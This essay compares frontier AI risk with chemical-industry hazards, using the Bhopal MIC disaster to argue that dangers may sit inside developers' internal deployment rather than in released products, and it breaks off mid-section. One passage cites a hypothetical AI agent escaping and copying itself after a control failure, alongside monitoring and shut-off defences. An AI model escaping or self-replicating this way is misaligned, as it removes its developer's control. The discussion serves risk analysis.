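# Bhopal and other chemical disasters as a comparison for the risks of frontier AI

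## Why compare AI with the chemical industry?

Carbaryl is an insecticide that American gardeners knew for decades by the brand name Sevin. It went on sale in 1956. According to Texas A&M's *When is Sevin not Sevin?* (2018), growers liked it because it was fairly cheap, killed many kinds of insect and usually let them harvest three days after spraying. It was mild enough towards mammals that people used it to kill fleas on their pets. The *chemicalWATCH Factsheet* from Beyond Pesticides, an American campaign group, puts US use at 10 to 15 million pounds a year. Most Sevin products switched to a different active ingredient in 2018.

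Union Carbide, an American chemical company, developed the insecticide carbaryl, and its Indian subsidiary made it at a plant in Bhopal. The plant used methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and reactive liquid. According to the University of Hertfordshire's pesticide database, MIC reacts with 1-naphthol to form carbaryl, a white crystalline solid that is stable in ordinary storage. In December 1984, a large quantity of MIC escaped from the plant as gas and killed thousands of people, more than any other accident in the chemical industry's history.

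Carbaryl itself could also cause harm. A 2016 fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists headaches, memory loss and muscle weakness among the effects of long exposure to low doses. The EPA was also concerned about homeowners who handled the product and toddlers who played on treated lawns. To address these risks, the company that held the registration gave up every use on pets except flea collars, and agreed to change the packaging, the pack sizes and the amount of active ingredient. Such measures could not make a tank of MIC safer. The product posed a small risk to each user and their family, wherever they lived, while the plant endangered its neighbours, including people who had never bought an insecticide.

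### Two measures and three classes

How widely businesses and households use a technology doesn't determine how many sites could cause its worst accident, though people often confuse the two. "Worst accident" here means the greatest damage that a single failure could plausibly do, not harm that adds up over a year. Cars, for example, kill a great many people annually, but no one crash kills thousands. A technology can be in wide use even though few sites could cause its worst accident, as was the case with the pesticide carbaryl.

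Taken together, the two measures separate three classes of technology.

| Class | Example | Who uses it | Where the worst accidents can start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuse | Electricity | Almost everyone | Wherever there is wiring, though each accident is small |
| Concentrated | Nuclear reactors | A small number of operators | At any of a few hundred reactors |
| Mixed | Chemicals | Almost everyone | At the plants and stores that hold large amounts of something dangerous |

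"Electricity" here means wires, motors and appliances, so a hydroelectric dam that bursts and drowns a valley counts as a hazard of dams. Although one could argue that nuclear power is also mixed because its output reaches millions of homes, it differs from the chemical industry in what customers receive. Homes get the same electricity from a reactor as from a coal plant, and the fuel, core and cooling system stay with the operator, whereas the chemical industry's customers take home chemicals.

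The class affects what a government should regulate. Wiring codes and fuses deal with most of what can go wrong with household electricity, while a nuclear regulator licenses and inspects each reactor. Chemicals need rules for the product and separate rules for the site, and a country can regulate one well while neglecting the other.

### Frontier AI, weights and internal deployment

People tend to form expectations about artificial intelligence by comparing it with an older technology. This is formally called choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to inform expectations about it. For example, an insurer prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers. Electricity and nuclear technology are popular reference classes for AI, and they lead to very different expectations.

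Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, correct a computer program and answer a medical question. Such a model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to the numbers to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of money. Running a finished copy takes far less, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can do it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet.

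A model therefore exists before any customer can use it. During that time, its developer tests it and may also use it, for instance to work on the company's own code and research. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before its release, or without releasing it at all. A model at this stage has almost no breadth of use, since only one organisation runs it. Whether it could also cause a serious accident is a separate question, and is disputed.

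### The case from slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument for expecting AI to behave like electricity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The argument still has a large audience, and Narayanan discussed it in October 2026 on *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show podcast.

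Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, laws and habits. A legal scholar reviewing their work for the online journal Jotwell gives the example of a company building its next language model (invention), someone turning it into a better tool for legal research (innovation), and law firms taking up the tool en masse (diffusion). In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs new methods with benchmark scores, products with studies of how much they help their users, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic statistics.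 A jump in benchmark scores is therefore evidence about invention, but little evidence about the later stages.

The later stages have been slow before. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which required changes in training and hiring and more autonomy for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

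Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. When they and their colleagues collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, they found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the hospital software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and so had already spotted the problem. The example shows why hospitals ought to be slow to adopt complicated models, but also that caution did not keep a bad one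 out.

Narayanan and Kapoor connect speed to safety by arguing that benefits and risks both arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The strongest version of their argument is that a model in a laboratory has not yet cured or injured anybody, and that to do much of either it has to go into a product, gain access to money, machinery or patients, and win the trust of the people responsible for them. At each step someone can test it, restrict it or reject it. People also extend trust gradually. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some "as quickly as possible", people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Small failures should therefore come before large ones and give regulators something to act on, as the stock market crash of May 2010 did when it led to automatic halts in trading. The journalist Derek Thompson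 summarises this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's history as an early period of safety chaos that lasts until regulation catches up.

The argument is hard to dismiss because it does not require AI to be weak or progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie in institutions and the physical world, and a better design does not remove them. To answer the argument, a critic has to find a kind of harm that bypasses the slow stages, since a more capable model is not enough to refute it.

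### Harms that do not wait for adoption

The chemical industry has already caused the kind of harm that slow adoption does little to limit. If American gardeners had taken forty years to adopt carbaryl, fewer toddlers would have played on treated lawns, and the EPA would have had longer to settle on a sensible pack size. People living near a carbaryl plant would have benefited much less. Demand does affect their risk somewhat, since nobody builds a plant without customers, and higher sales can mean more plants and larger stocks. But a plant that serves a modest market can still hold a lethal quantity of MIC.

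Whether frontier AI has harms of this sort is an open question, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of the point. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates two arguments that readers had tended to merge. Their forecast for jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their view of deliberate misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They treat misuse separately because an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to rearrange its work around a model, but a criminal can use the same model to attack the hospital's network the day he gets access to it.

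Misuse needs an attacker, however, and Bhopal is usually discussed as an accident. A closer parallel would be a failure inside the organisation that holds the model, before the model has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar case in the 2025 essay: a failure of control at a "relatively inconspicuous deployer", after which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) escapes and copies itself. They treat this as misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero or something more. They doubt it partly for the same reason that the paperclip buyer's customers and neighbours are protected: trust is built gradually, so an unreliable system would fail at small jobs first. That is a good answer for a bank deciding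 whether to buy a model. It seems weaker for the company that built the model, which can put it to work immediately, and for which the trial period may also be the dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer other defences, such as monitoring, strict limits on a system's access and automatic shut-offs, but these would have to work without help from slow diffusion.

Whether slow diffusion protects against AI accidents depends on what "deployment" covers. If it includes internal deployment, the risks of accident arise from deployment almost by definition, since weights that nobody runs do nothing. But slow diffusion is then little comfort, because internal deployment needs only one adopter. If "deployment" means release to outside customers, slow diffusion offers real protection, but the premise that the serious risks begin at release is doubtful. At Bhopal, the lethal substance was in a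 tank at the factory and was never an ingredient in the pesticide sold to gardeners.

Narayanan and Kapoor have named a condition under which they could be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement would presumably begin as internal deployment at the developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect slow human and organisational change to limit social transformation more than progress in capabilities does, though they have also founded a research organisation that plans to measure how close recursive self-improvement is.

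Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, a diffuse technology, for the pace of change, but with nuclear power, a concentrated one, for accidents, because they expect the damage to be local. They don't consider chemicals, which are widely used but also involve dangerous sites. The omission matters for policy because they think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. If frontier AI is diffuse, that focus is right, and licensing or inspecting laboratories would cost a great deal and prevent little. If it is mixed, like chemicals, rules about use would protect the public from the equivalent of a badly labelled insecticide but would not regulate the equivalent of the plant that makes it.

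## What happened at Bhopal?

On the evening of Sunday 2 December 1984, tank 610 at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal held about 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC). It was one of three stainless steel tanks under a concrete deck. MIC boils at only 39 °C, and its vapour is twice as heavy as air.

The plant had made its last batch of MIC on 22 October and was due to close for good at the end of the year. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), an anniversary issue of the British chemical engineering journal Loss Prevention Bulletin, reports that the staff still had to turn the leftover MIC into carbaryl. To get it out of the tank, they had to push it with nitrogen gas. They tried on 30 November and again on 1 December, but the tank would not hold pressure.

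### The night of 2–3 December

There are two detailed timetables of the night. One comes from Union Carbide's March 1985 report, which Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarises. Ayres and Rohatgi compiled the other, which names the workers, in *Bhopal* (1987). (Rohatgi ran a government research laboratory in the city at the time.) The timetables agree on the order of events but differ by up to half an hour on the times.

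At about 9:30 p.m. a worker named R. Khan was ordered to wash out some pipes in the MIC unit, and by 10:30 the water was running. At some point, through those pipes or by another route, roughly half a tonne of water got into tank 610. At 10:20 the pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar, barely above atmospheric pressure. The shift changed at 10:45. At 11:00 the control room gauge showed 1.7 bar, which was still within the normal range, and the new operator may not have known how low the pressure had been forty minutes earlier. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, the operator and his supervisor assumed that the instruments were faulty.

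By 11:30 workers elsewhere in the plant had stinging eyes, and they went looking for a leak. One of them found a steady drip on the outside of the MIC unit and reported it at 11:45. Small leaks were common at the plant, and the supervisor decided to deal with this one after the tea break.

Soon after midnight, the pressure in the tank passed 4.8 bar, the highest the gauge could show. This happened at about 12:15 a.m. according to Union Carbide's timetable, but Ayres and Rohatgi write that the pressure was still climbing at 12:40. The supervisor ran out to the tank, felt heat coming off it, and heard rumbling below and a screech from the relief valve. The valve, which opens automatically when the pressure gets too high, kept the tank from bursting, but it released the tank's contents through the vent pipes into the air about 30 metres above the ground.

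A layer of warmer air above the city kept the gas low, and a light wind carried it towards the shantytowns beside the plant, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). People woke coughing and choking, with burning eyes, and some died in their beds. Few knew what was happening. Nazia Farooqui, who was a baby then, recounts in Loss Prevention Bulletin's anniversary issue that a neighbour told her family to get out because there might be riots. Her father drove all five of them away on one scooter. At the railway station, the stationmaster Harish Dhurve died with several colleagues while trying to stop more trains from coming in.

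An operator sounded the toxic gas alarm inside the plant at 12:30 or 1:00, depending on the source. According to the French ministry, the public siren did not sound until about 2:30, when nearly all the gas had already escaped and the relief valve was closing. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that staff silenced the public alarm after it first sounded. It also quotes T. R. Chouhan, who wrote in his 1994 book on the disaster that an alteration had left this alarm audible only inside the factory.

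A siren would have helped only people who knew what to do when they heard it. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, writes that a wet cloth over the mouth and nose might have saved many lives, if people had also known to stay indoors or to move across the wind instead of with it. Neither the public nor the emergency services had a way to learn this, because there was no emergency plan for the area outside the plant. The hospitals filled up, and doctors did not know which gas had poisoned their patients.

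### The chemistry

MIC reacts with water to give methylamine and carbon dioxide:

CH₃NCO + H₂O → CH₃NH₂ + CO₂

The reaction gives off heat, and the carbon dioxide raises the pressure in a closed tank. The methylamine can then react with a second molecule of MIC, and the product of that reaction can react with a third. One molecule of water can therefore use up about three molecules of MIC.

There was far more MIC than the water could have used up. A molecule of MIC weighs about 57 units and a molecule of water about 18, so 42 tonnes of MIC contain roughly 26 molecules for each molecule in 500 kg of water. Even if every molecule of water used up three of MIC, 23 of the 26 would be left over. Union Carbide's investigators thought there was between 450 and 900 kg of water, and even 900 kg could have used up only about a fifth of the MIC.

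The rest did not need water, because MIC also reacts with itself. Three molecules join into a ring called a trimer, a solid at room temperature:

3 CH₃NCO → (CH₃NCO)₃

Ayres and Rohatgi report that a kilogram of MIC gives off about 1.26 megajoules when it forms trimer, nearly as much as the 1.35 megajoules it gives off when it reacts with water. The reaction with water stops when the water runs out, but trimer can keep forming for as long as there is MIC. Trimer also forms faster as the MIC warms up, and by their figures the reaction can be 200 times as fast at 25 °C as at 0 °C. A runaway starts when the heat from the reaction speeds it up so much that it produces more heat than the tank can lose.

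Iron makes the self-reaction even faster. *A Study on the Determining Role of Timely Emergency Management* (Fabiano, Seay and colleagues, 2016) quotes Union Carbide data in which MIC at 20 °C took 23 hours to run away without a catalyst, but only an hour with 1–3% iron chloride. The 23-hour figure presumably applies to MIC that already contained water, since the contents of tank 610 had sat at 15–20 °C for six weeks without running away. On the night of the disaster, the operators had about an hour to respond.

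The company's chemists attributed the iron to corrosion of the tank by chloroform, a solvent used in making MIC. The last batch to go into tank 610 contained 12–16% chloroform, against a permitted maximum of 0.5%. When heated, chloroform breaks down and releases chloride, which attacks stainless steel. The iron, chromium and nickel in the residue were in the right proportions to have come from the tank wall. Fiona Macleod and Richard Shone, writing in the anniversary issue, think the water more likely carried in rust from the vent pipes. Both could be true, because a little rust might have started the reaction before the hot tank began to corrode. The residue is poor evidence about the first few minutes, since the temperature had passed 200 °C by the end.

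Most of the MIC that escaped had boiled off in the heat without reacting. The tank still held an estimated 12.5 tonnes of residue afterwards, about half of it trimer, so between 28 and 30 tonnes had escaped. Many accounts say 40 tonnes or more, which is roughly what the tank originally held, without subtracting the residue.

### Would the safeguards have coped?

The plant had several systems to prevent or limit a release. Union Carbide's own investigators and the Indian government's agreed that the managers of the loss-making plant had let most of these systems lapse.

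| Safeguard | Purpose | State on the night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C, where it reacts slowly | Off since June, with no refrigerant in it |
| Temperature alarm | Warn the control room that a reaction had started | Disconnected, because it rang all the time once the cooling was off |
| Spare tank (619) | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Almost empty, but its faulty gauge read about 20% full |
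| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October |
| Flare | Burn gas that the scrubber let through | Cut off, with a corroded section of its pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Spray escaping gas out of the air | Available, but too low |

If the refrigeration unit had kept the MIC cold before the water entered, the staff would have had more time, because the reactions would have started slowly and the liquid would have had much further to warm before it boiled. But the unit could not have removed heat fast enough to stop a runaway reaction. It was a "30-ton" unit, which means it could remove about 105 kilowatts of heat. Fabiano and colleagues estimate that an hour after the water started to enter, its reaction with MIC was producing about 340 kilowatts.

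Fabiano and colleagues calculate that, if the water began to enter at 10:00 p.m., someone had to shut it off by about 10:45 to stop the runaway reaction with a reasonable margin of safety. The raised pressure did not appear on the gauge until 11:00. The tanks had no high-pressure alarm, and high readings had become common because the staff now kept the tanks sealed under pressure between transfers. Only the temperature alarm might have gone off early enough, and an operator would still have had to believe it.

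Once the relief valve opened, the first safeguard was the scrubber, an 18-metre tower in which caustic soda trickled down through the rising gas. Ayres and Rohatgi give its full capacity as about eight tonnes of MIC an hour. If 28 to 30 tonnes escaped over two hours, the average rate was 14 or 15 tonnes an hour, nearly twice that capacity. A scrubber working perfectly from the first minute would have dealt with 16 tonnes and let 12 to 14 tonnes through. More would probably have escaped in practice, because the gas did not come out at a steady rate. In fact, the supervisor started the pumps by hand after the pressure had shot up, and the flow meter showed no flow, though later investigation suggested that some caustic soda had circulated.

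Nobody knows how much of the remainder the flare would have burned. It was built mainly to burn waste gas from other parts of the plant, but its designers also meant it to take gas from the MIC tanks. Macleod thinks a lit and connected flare could have greatly reduced the harm and possibly prevented it. The anniversary issue leaves the question open.

The water curtain was designed for spills on the ground and would have failed whatever its condition. Its spray could knock down small amounts of gas up to a height of 12 or 15 metres, and the gas was escaping at about 30 metres. Single jets could reach 35 metres if the crew ran them one at a time, but the water pressure was too low that night.

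Fabiano and colleagues conclude that the safety equipment failed because it was unavailable, not because it was too small. The French ministry calls the scrubber undersized, and the scrubber's capacity suggests the ministry is right, at least for a release this large. But Fabiano and colleagues are right about what happened before the gas reached the scrubber, which mattered more. Cold MIC, a working alarm and an operator who turned off a tap could have prevented a release too large for the scrubber to handle.

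### How did the water get in?

Investigators agree that water set off the reaction, but more than forty years later they still disagree about how it reached the tank. A lot of money depended on the answer. Careless maintenance would have weakened Union Carbide's position in court, but if an angry worker had put the water there deliberately, the company could argue that no plant can protect itself against its own staff.

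The official Indian explanation, given in *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), is that the water came from pipe washing. Khan was hosing out pipes more than 100 metres from tank 610. Before such a job, maintenance workers were supposed to insert a slip blind, a metal plate that closes off the pipe completely, but Khan said nobody had. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* describes the water's supposed route. The drains were partly clogged, so the water backed up and got past a valve that did not seal. It entered the pipe that collected gas from the relief valves, crossed through a connecting line into a second vent pipe, and ran down into the tank.

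This explanation fits the timing and the fact that the tank had not held pressure for days. If nitrogen could leak out through the vent pipes, water could perhaps leak in. Union Carbide's own report of March 1985 treated it as one of two possible routes. Most of the objections concern the piping. The water would have had to climb about seven metres and travel a long way through several valves that should have been closed, and critics doubt that a hose gave enough pressure. Some of those valves sealed perfectly when investigators tested them more than a year later. Investigators also found no water when they drilled into the lowest point of the vent pipe two months after the accident. Macleod replies that the rush of hot gas could have cleared the pipe, and that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened to help with the washing.

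Union Carbide later blamed the disaster on sabotage. Kalelkar (1988) made the case in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, on behalf of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm the company had hired. Kalelkar said that water had entered "with virtual certainty" through a hose attached directly to the tank, and that someone had attached it on purpose. Macleod lists the evidence: a missing pressure gauge, which would have left an opening for a hose; a hose left running; altered log sheets; and a commotion around the tea break. All of it is circumstantial, and everyone on the shift disputed it. The Indian scientists had already dismissed the idea in 1985, when a press release with their report called sabotage "obviously an afterthought" (quoted in a news story that Sikh Heritage Education reproduces).

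Kalelkar argues that someone connected a hose next to the tank and that this person meant harm. The first claim is stronger, because a hose there avoids all the problems with distance, height and closed valves. But even if it is true, the person may not have meant any harm.

Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, argues in a 2016 book and again in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) that the water came from a hose, but without sabotage. He starts from tank 610's failure to hold pressure, which staff had been struggling with all weekend. Solid trimer had built up in the rusty vent pipes, as it often did, and had probably stopped the tank's vent valve from closing. Workers usually washed trimer out with water. Bloch thinks they connected a hose just above the tank to flush the vent valve, and relied on a single closed valve, known as the common valve, to keep the water out of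 the MIC. That valve was also clogged, so it would have felt shut when a worker turned the handle, but the water washed the deposit away and ran down into the tank.

Bloch's account fits more of the evidence than the other two. It explains why someone might have removed a pressure gauge and attached a hose, and it connects the accident to a fault that both sides had documented. Court records describe corroded, choked pipes and leaking valves. The excess chloroform also fits, since a blocked vent would have disturbed the distillation that was supposed to remove it. But the account is still a reconstruction. Bloch and Vaughen say only that the common valve was "likely" leaking, and the anniversary issue, though it favours their account, says the exact route may never be known.

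Macleod also describes two less popular theories. In one, a worker mistook a water line for a nitrogen line, although the lines had different colours and nozzles. Macleod points out that British drivers put the wrong fuel in their cars about 150,000 times a year. In the other, water and other contaminants seeped in over the six weeks when the tank stood without nitrogen pressure. Chemists reproduced the residue in a laboratory by adding all the water at once, which shows that a single dose would have been enough but does not rule out a slow leak.

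A prompt and independent investigation might have settled the matter. India's Central Bureau of Investigation took control of the site, and Union Carbide's team could not promptly interview the people who had been on shift. The company's Van Mynen said this limited the team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. Some interviews took place only after a year. The state government appointed a judge to run an inquiry but dissolved the inquiry in December 1985. Macleod suspects that officials feared a finding of shared blame, which could have reduced the compensation. The possibility of lower compensation gave the company a reason to blame a worker and the Indian government a reason not to look too closely at what the workers had done.

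### Why the death tolls differ

Published tolls run from about 2,000 to more than 15,000. Most of the difference comes from what was being counted, and over how long.

The lowest figures cover the first hours or days. The French ministry gives the state government's count of 2,259 people who died "immediately", out of a total of 3,787 deaths. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, also reports about 3,800 deaths but describes all of them as immediate. A 1993 medical review, *The Bhopal accident and methyl isocyanate toxicity*, puts the deaths within three days at over 3,000. Broughton also cites estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days. Bodies were hard to count in crowded, informal settlements, and many residents fled the city and never came back.

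The highest official figures seem to be largely counts of successful compensation claims. In 2006 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the gas had killed 15,248 people and injured 554,895. Broughton reports the same injury figure for compensation awards made by October 2003, along with awards for 15,310 deaths. Such a count can include people who died years later of damaged lungs, and it may include some who would have died anyway. It can miss victims whose families had left or could not produce the paperwork. Broughton also mentions reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the following two decades.

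The lower death counts are the relevant ones for estimating how many people the gas from a single tank killed that night, though they are probably too low. The higher counts better reflect the accident's eventual toll on the city.

### The settlement

In March 1985 India passed a law that made the government the sole legal representative of the victims. An American judge later sent the lawsuits filed in the United States to India. In 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay the government $470 million to end all claims, in a settlement mediated by the Indian Supreme Court. The sum rested partly on an estimate, disputed even then, of 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities. The number of successful claims turned out to be far higher, but the sum was not increased to match.

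The settlement came to about $818 for each of the 574,304 claims that eventually succeeded. Broughton reports that families of the dead received an average of $2,200. Macleod puts the usual award for a death at around 100,000 rupees, about five years of an average wage. Many families spent part of it on doctors, lawyers and loan interest while trying to prove their claims, and some were still waiting in 2004. The settlement set aside no money for cleaning up the site.

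Broughton compares these awards with what American courts were giving people with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, in cases against companies including Union Carbide. At those rates, the bill for Bhopal would have exceeded $10 billion, more than the company was worth and insured for in 1984. Union Carbide's share price rose by $2, or about 7%, when it announced the $470 million settlement, so investors had evidently been expecting something worse.

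## Why did the danger lie in a chemical no customer bought?

The MIC that escaped at Bhopal was a hazardous intermediate, a dangerous chemical that a factory makes and then uses up to make its products. A few other pesticide companies bought MIC to make their own products, but farmers and gardeners had no use for it.

### From phosgene to powder

The Bhopal plant started with carbon monoxide and chlorine, which it combined to make phosgene, a poisonous gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. As Loss Prevention Bulletin describes the process, phosgene then reacted with methylamine, a close relative of ammonia:

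COCl₂ + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NHCOCl + HCl

Heat split the result into MIC and hydrogen chloride:

CH₃NHCOCl → CH₃NCO + HCl

The plant distilled the MIC, stored it in the underground tanks and piped it to a second unit as needed. There it reacted with 1-naphthol to form carbaryl:

C₁₀H₇OH + CH₃NCO → C₁₀H₇OCONHCH₃

Every atom of the MIC ends up in the carbaryl. MIC accounts for 57 of the 201 units of mass in a carbaryl molecule, so the 42 tonnes in tank 610 could have made about 148 tonnes of insecticide. MIC's isocyanate group, –N=C=O, reacts readily with compounds that contain an –OH group, including both naphthol and water, so MIC is useful and dangerous for much the same reason. Making carbaryl uses up the isocyanate group. After the disaster, the staff disposed of the plant's remaining MIC by turning it into carbaryl, finishing by 22 December.

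### How much safer is the product?

The first three rows below come from the *Chemical Datasheet* for MIC and a similar sheet for carbaryl, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes for emergency crews. The last row follows from those rows. Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates.

| | MIC | Carbaryl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form at room temperature | Liquid that boils at 39 °C | Solid that breaks down before it boils |
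| Vapour pressure | 348 mmHg at 20 °C | Below 0.00004 mmHg at 25 °C |
| Level in air immediately dangerous to life or health | 0.12 parts per million (about 0.3 mg per cubic metre) | 100 mg per cubic metre |
| Most vapour that air can hold | About 1,100,000 mg per cubic metre | About 0.4 mg per cubic metre |

By the danger levels, MIC in the air is about 350 times as dangerous as the same weight of carbaryl. That ratio is uncertain, because the level for MIC depends on which harm is used to set it. NIOSH's *Immediately Dangerous to Life or Health (IDLH) Value Profile* (2016), from the US workplace health institute, bases the current level on severe harm to pregnant animals and their young, divided by a safety factor of 30. An older level of 3 parts per million, given in CDC's *Methyl isocyanate*, is based on experiments with volunteers, whose eyes watered within 50 seconds at 5 parts per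 million and who found 21 parts per million unbearable. With the older level, MIC is only about 14 times as dangerous.

The two chemicals differ far more in how easily they get into the air. MIC's vapour pressure is more than eight million times carbaryl's. Carbaryl vapour cannot reach even a hundredth of the dangerous level, so someone can inhale a harmful dose only as dust or spray. The air just above a pool of MIC at 20 °C can hold about 150,000 times the older, more lenient danger level. Smell gives little warning, since people notice MIC only at about 2 parts per million, well above the current danger level.

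Carbaryl is still a poison. NPIC's *Carbaryl Fact Sheet* (2016), from a pesticide information service at Oregon State University, reports that more than 190 American products contained it, that the EPA classes it as likely to cause cancer, and that it is highly toxic to honey bees. But carbaryl is a powder, so if a sack splits open in a warehouse, most of it stays on the floor.

### Why keep a stock?

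A factory seldom uses up MIC at the same rate as it makes it, though in principle it could. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) explains why, using a plant at Institute, West Virginia, that made carbaryl by the same route as Bhopal. The MIC unit there worked best when it ran continuously, but the carbaryl reactor ran for 12 days and then stopped for three so that workers could dissolve the solids that had built up inside. Carbaryl production also followed the farming calendar and needed MIC for only four or five months of the year, while the plant made another pesticide, aldicarb, in batches all year.

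Suppose a carbaryl reactor uses 10 tonnes of MIC a day for 12 days and then stops for three days of cleaning. It needs 120 tonnes in each 15-day cycle, so the MIC unit can run steadily at 8 tonnes a day. During the three idle days, 24 tonnes of MIC build up, and the reactor then draws the stock down by 2 tonnes a day over the next 12 days. Routine cleaning alone therefore requires storing up to 24 tonnes, not much less than the amount that escaped at Bhopal. If the MIC unit broke down when the stock was at its peak, the reactor could run for another 2.4 days.

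The real plant's own limit on stored MIC was 200,000 pounds, about 91 tonnes. According to the National Research Council, this covered about ten days of normal production or three days of high production. Daily use ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds over the years, so a full stock could have lasted from two to 40 days. A company that sizes its stock for its busiest weeks will have much more than it needs when production is slow.

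Safety is also an argument for keeping a stock of MIC. Without one, the MIC unit would have to stop whenever the carbaryl reactor did, and accidents are most likely when a unit is starting up or shutting down. Because of the stock at Bhopal, the unit that used the MIC was still running on the night of the disaster, nearly six weeks after the MIC unit had shut down.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

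In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture that, according to the National Research Council, questioned the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and then adding equipment to contain it. He wanted engineers to try first to remove the hazard or reduce it.

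Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design and usually divide it into four strategies. They can substitute a less dangerous chemical, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions (for example by diluting or cooling the chemical), or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. They try these strategies before turning to walls and dikes, to equipment that has to switch on, such as a scrubber, and to procedures, such as a rule that workers must block off a pipe before washing it.

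A smaller stock helps mainly by limiting the worst case. A scrubber makes a large release less likely, but if it fails, the whole tank can still escape. Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in 10,000, and fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a trillion. At Bhopal the failures were related, as the National Research Council points out, so this calculation would have greatly underestimated the risk. The most that can escape from a small tank does not depend on whether the safeguards fail independently.

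Cooling fits the idea of inherent safety less well than the other strategies. Many engineers count refrigeration as a way to moderate a hazard, but a common definition of inherent safety requires the reduction in hazard to be permanent and inseparable from the process. Bhopal's managers could switch off the refrigeration more easily than they could have replaced a small tank with a larger one.

A smaller tank can also move the danger somewhere else. A plant that buys its chemical may have to switch from rail deliveries to lorries, which each carry about a tenth as much as a railway tank car. More journeys mean more chances of a crash, perhaps in a town whose firefighters have never handled the substance. Engineers therefore call a design "inherently safer" only with respect to a particular hazard, and avoid calling any plant "inherently safe".

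### Carbaryl without the tank

Union Carbide already knew how to make carbaryl without MIC. From 1961 to 1977 it combined the same three ingredients at Institute in a different order, reacting phosgene with 1-naphthol first and then reacting the product with methylamine. This route still needed phosgene, corroded the equipment, produced a lot of waste and turned only 86% of the naphthol into carbaryl, compared with 92% by the MIC route. New American laws against air and water pollution added to the pressure to change, and the company switched to MIC in 1978. The National Research Council thinks the switch may have lowered the total risk at Institute, depending on how much damage the pollution did and how likely a large leak was. That is possible, but pollution from a known waste stream is much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster that has not yet happened.

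Another option was to keep MIC but make it only as needed. DuPont, an American chemical company, used to buy MIC from Institute for an insecticide called methomyl, which it made at La Porte, Texas. Restrictions on transporting MIC after Bhopal cut off this supply, and by June 1985 DuPont had its own process. Methylamine and carbon monoxide form N-methylformamide, which then reacts with oxygen over palladium at a very high temperature:

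2 CH₃NHCHO + O₂ → 2 CH₃NCO + 2 H₂O

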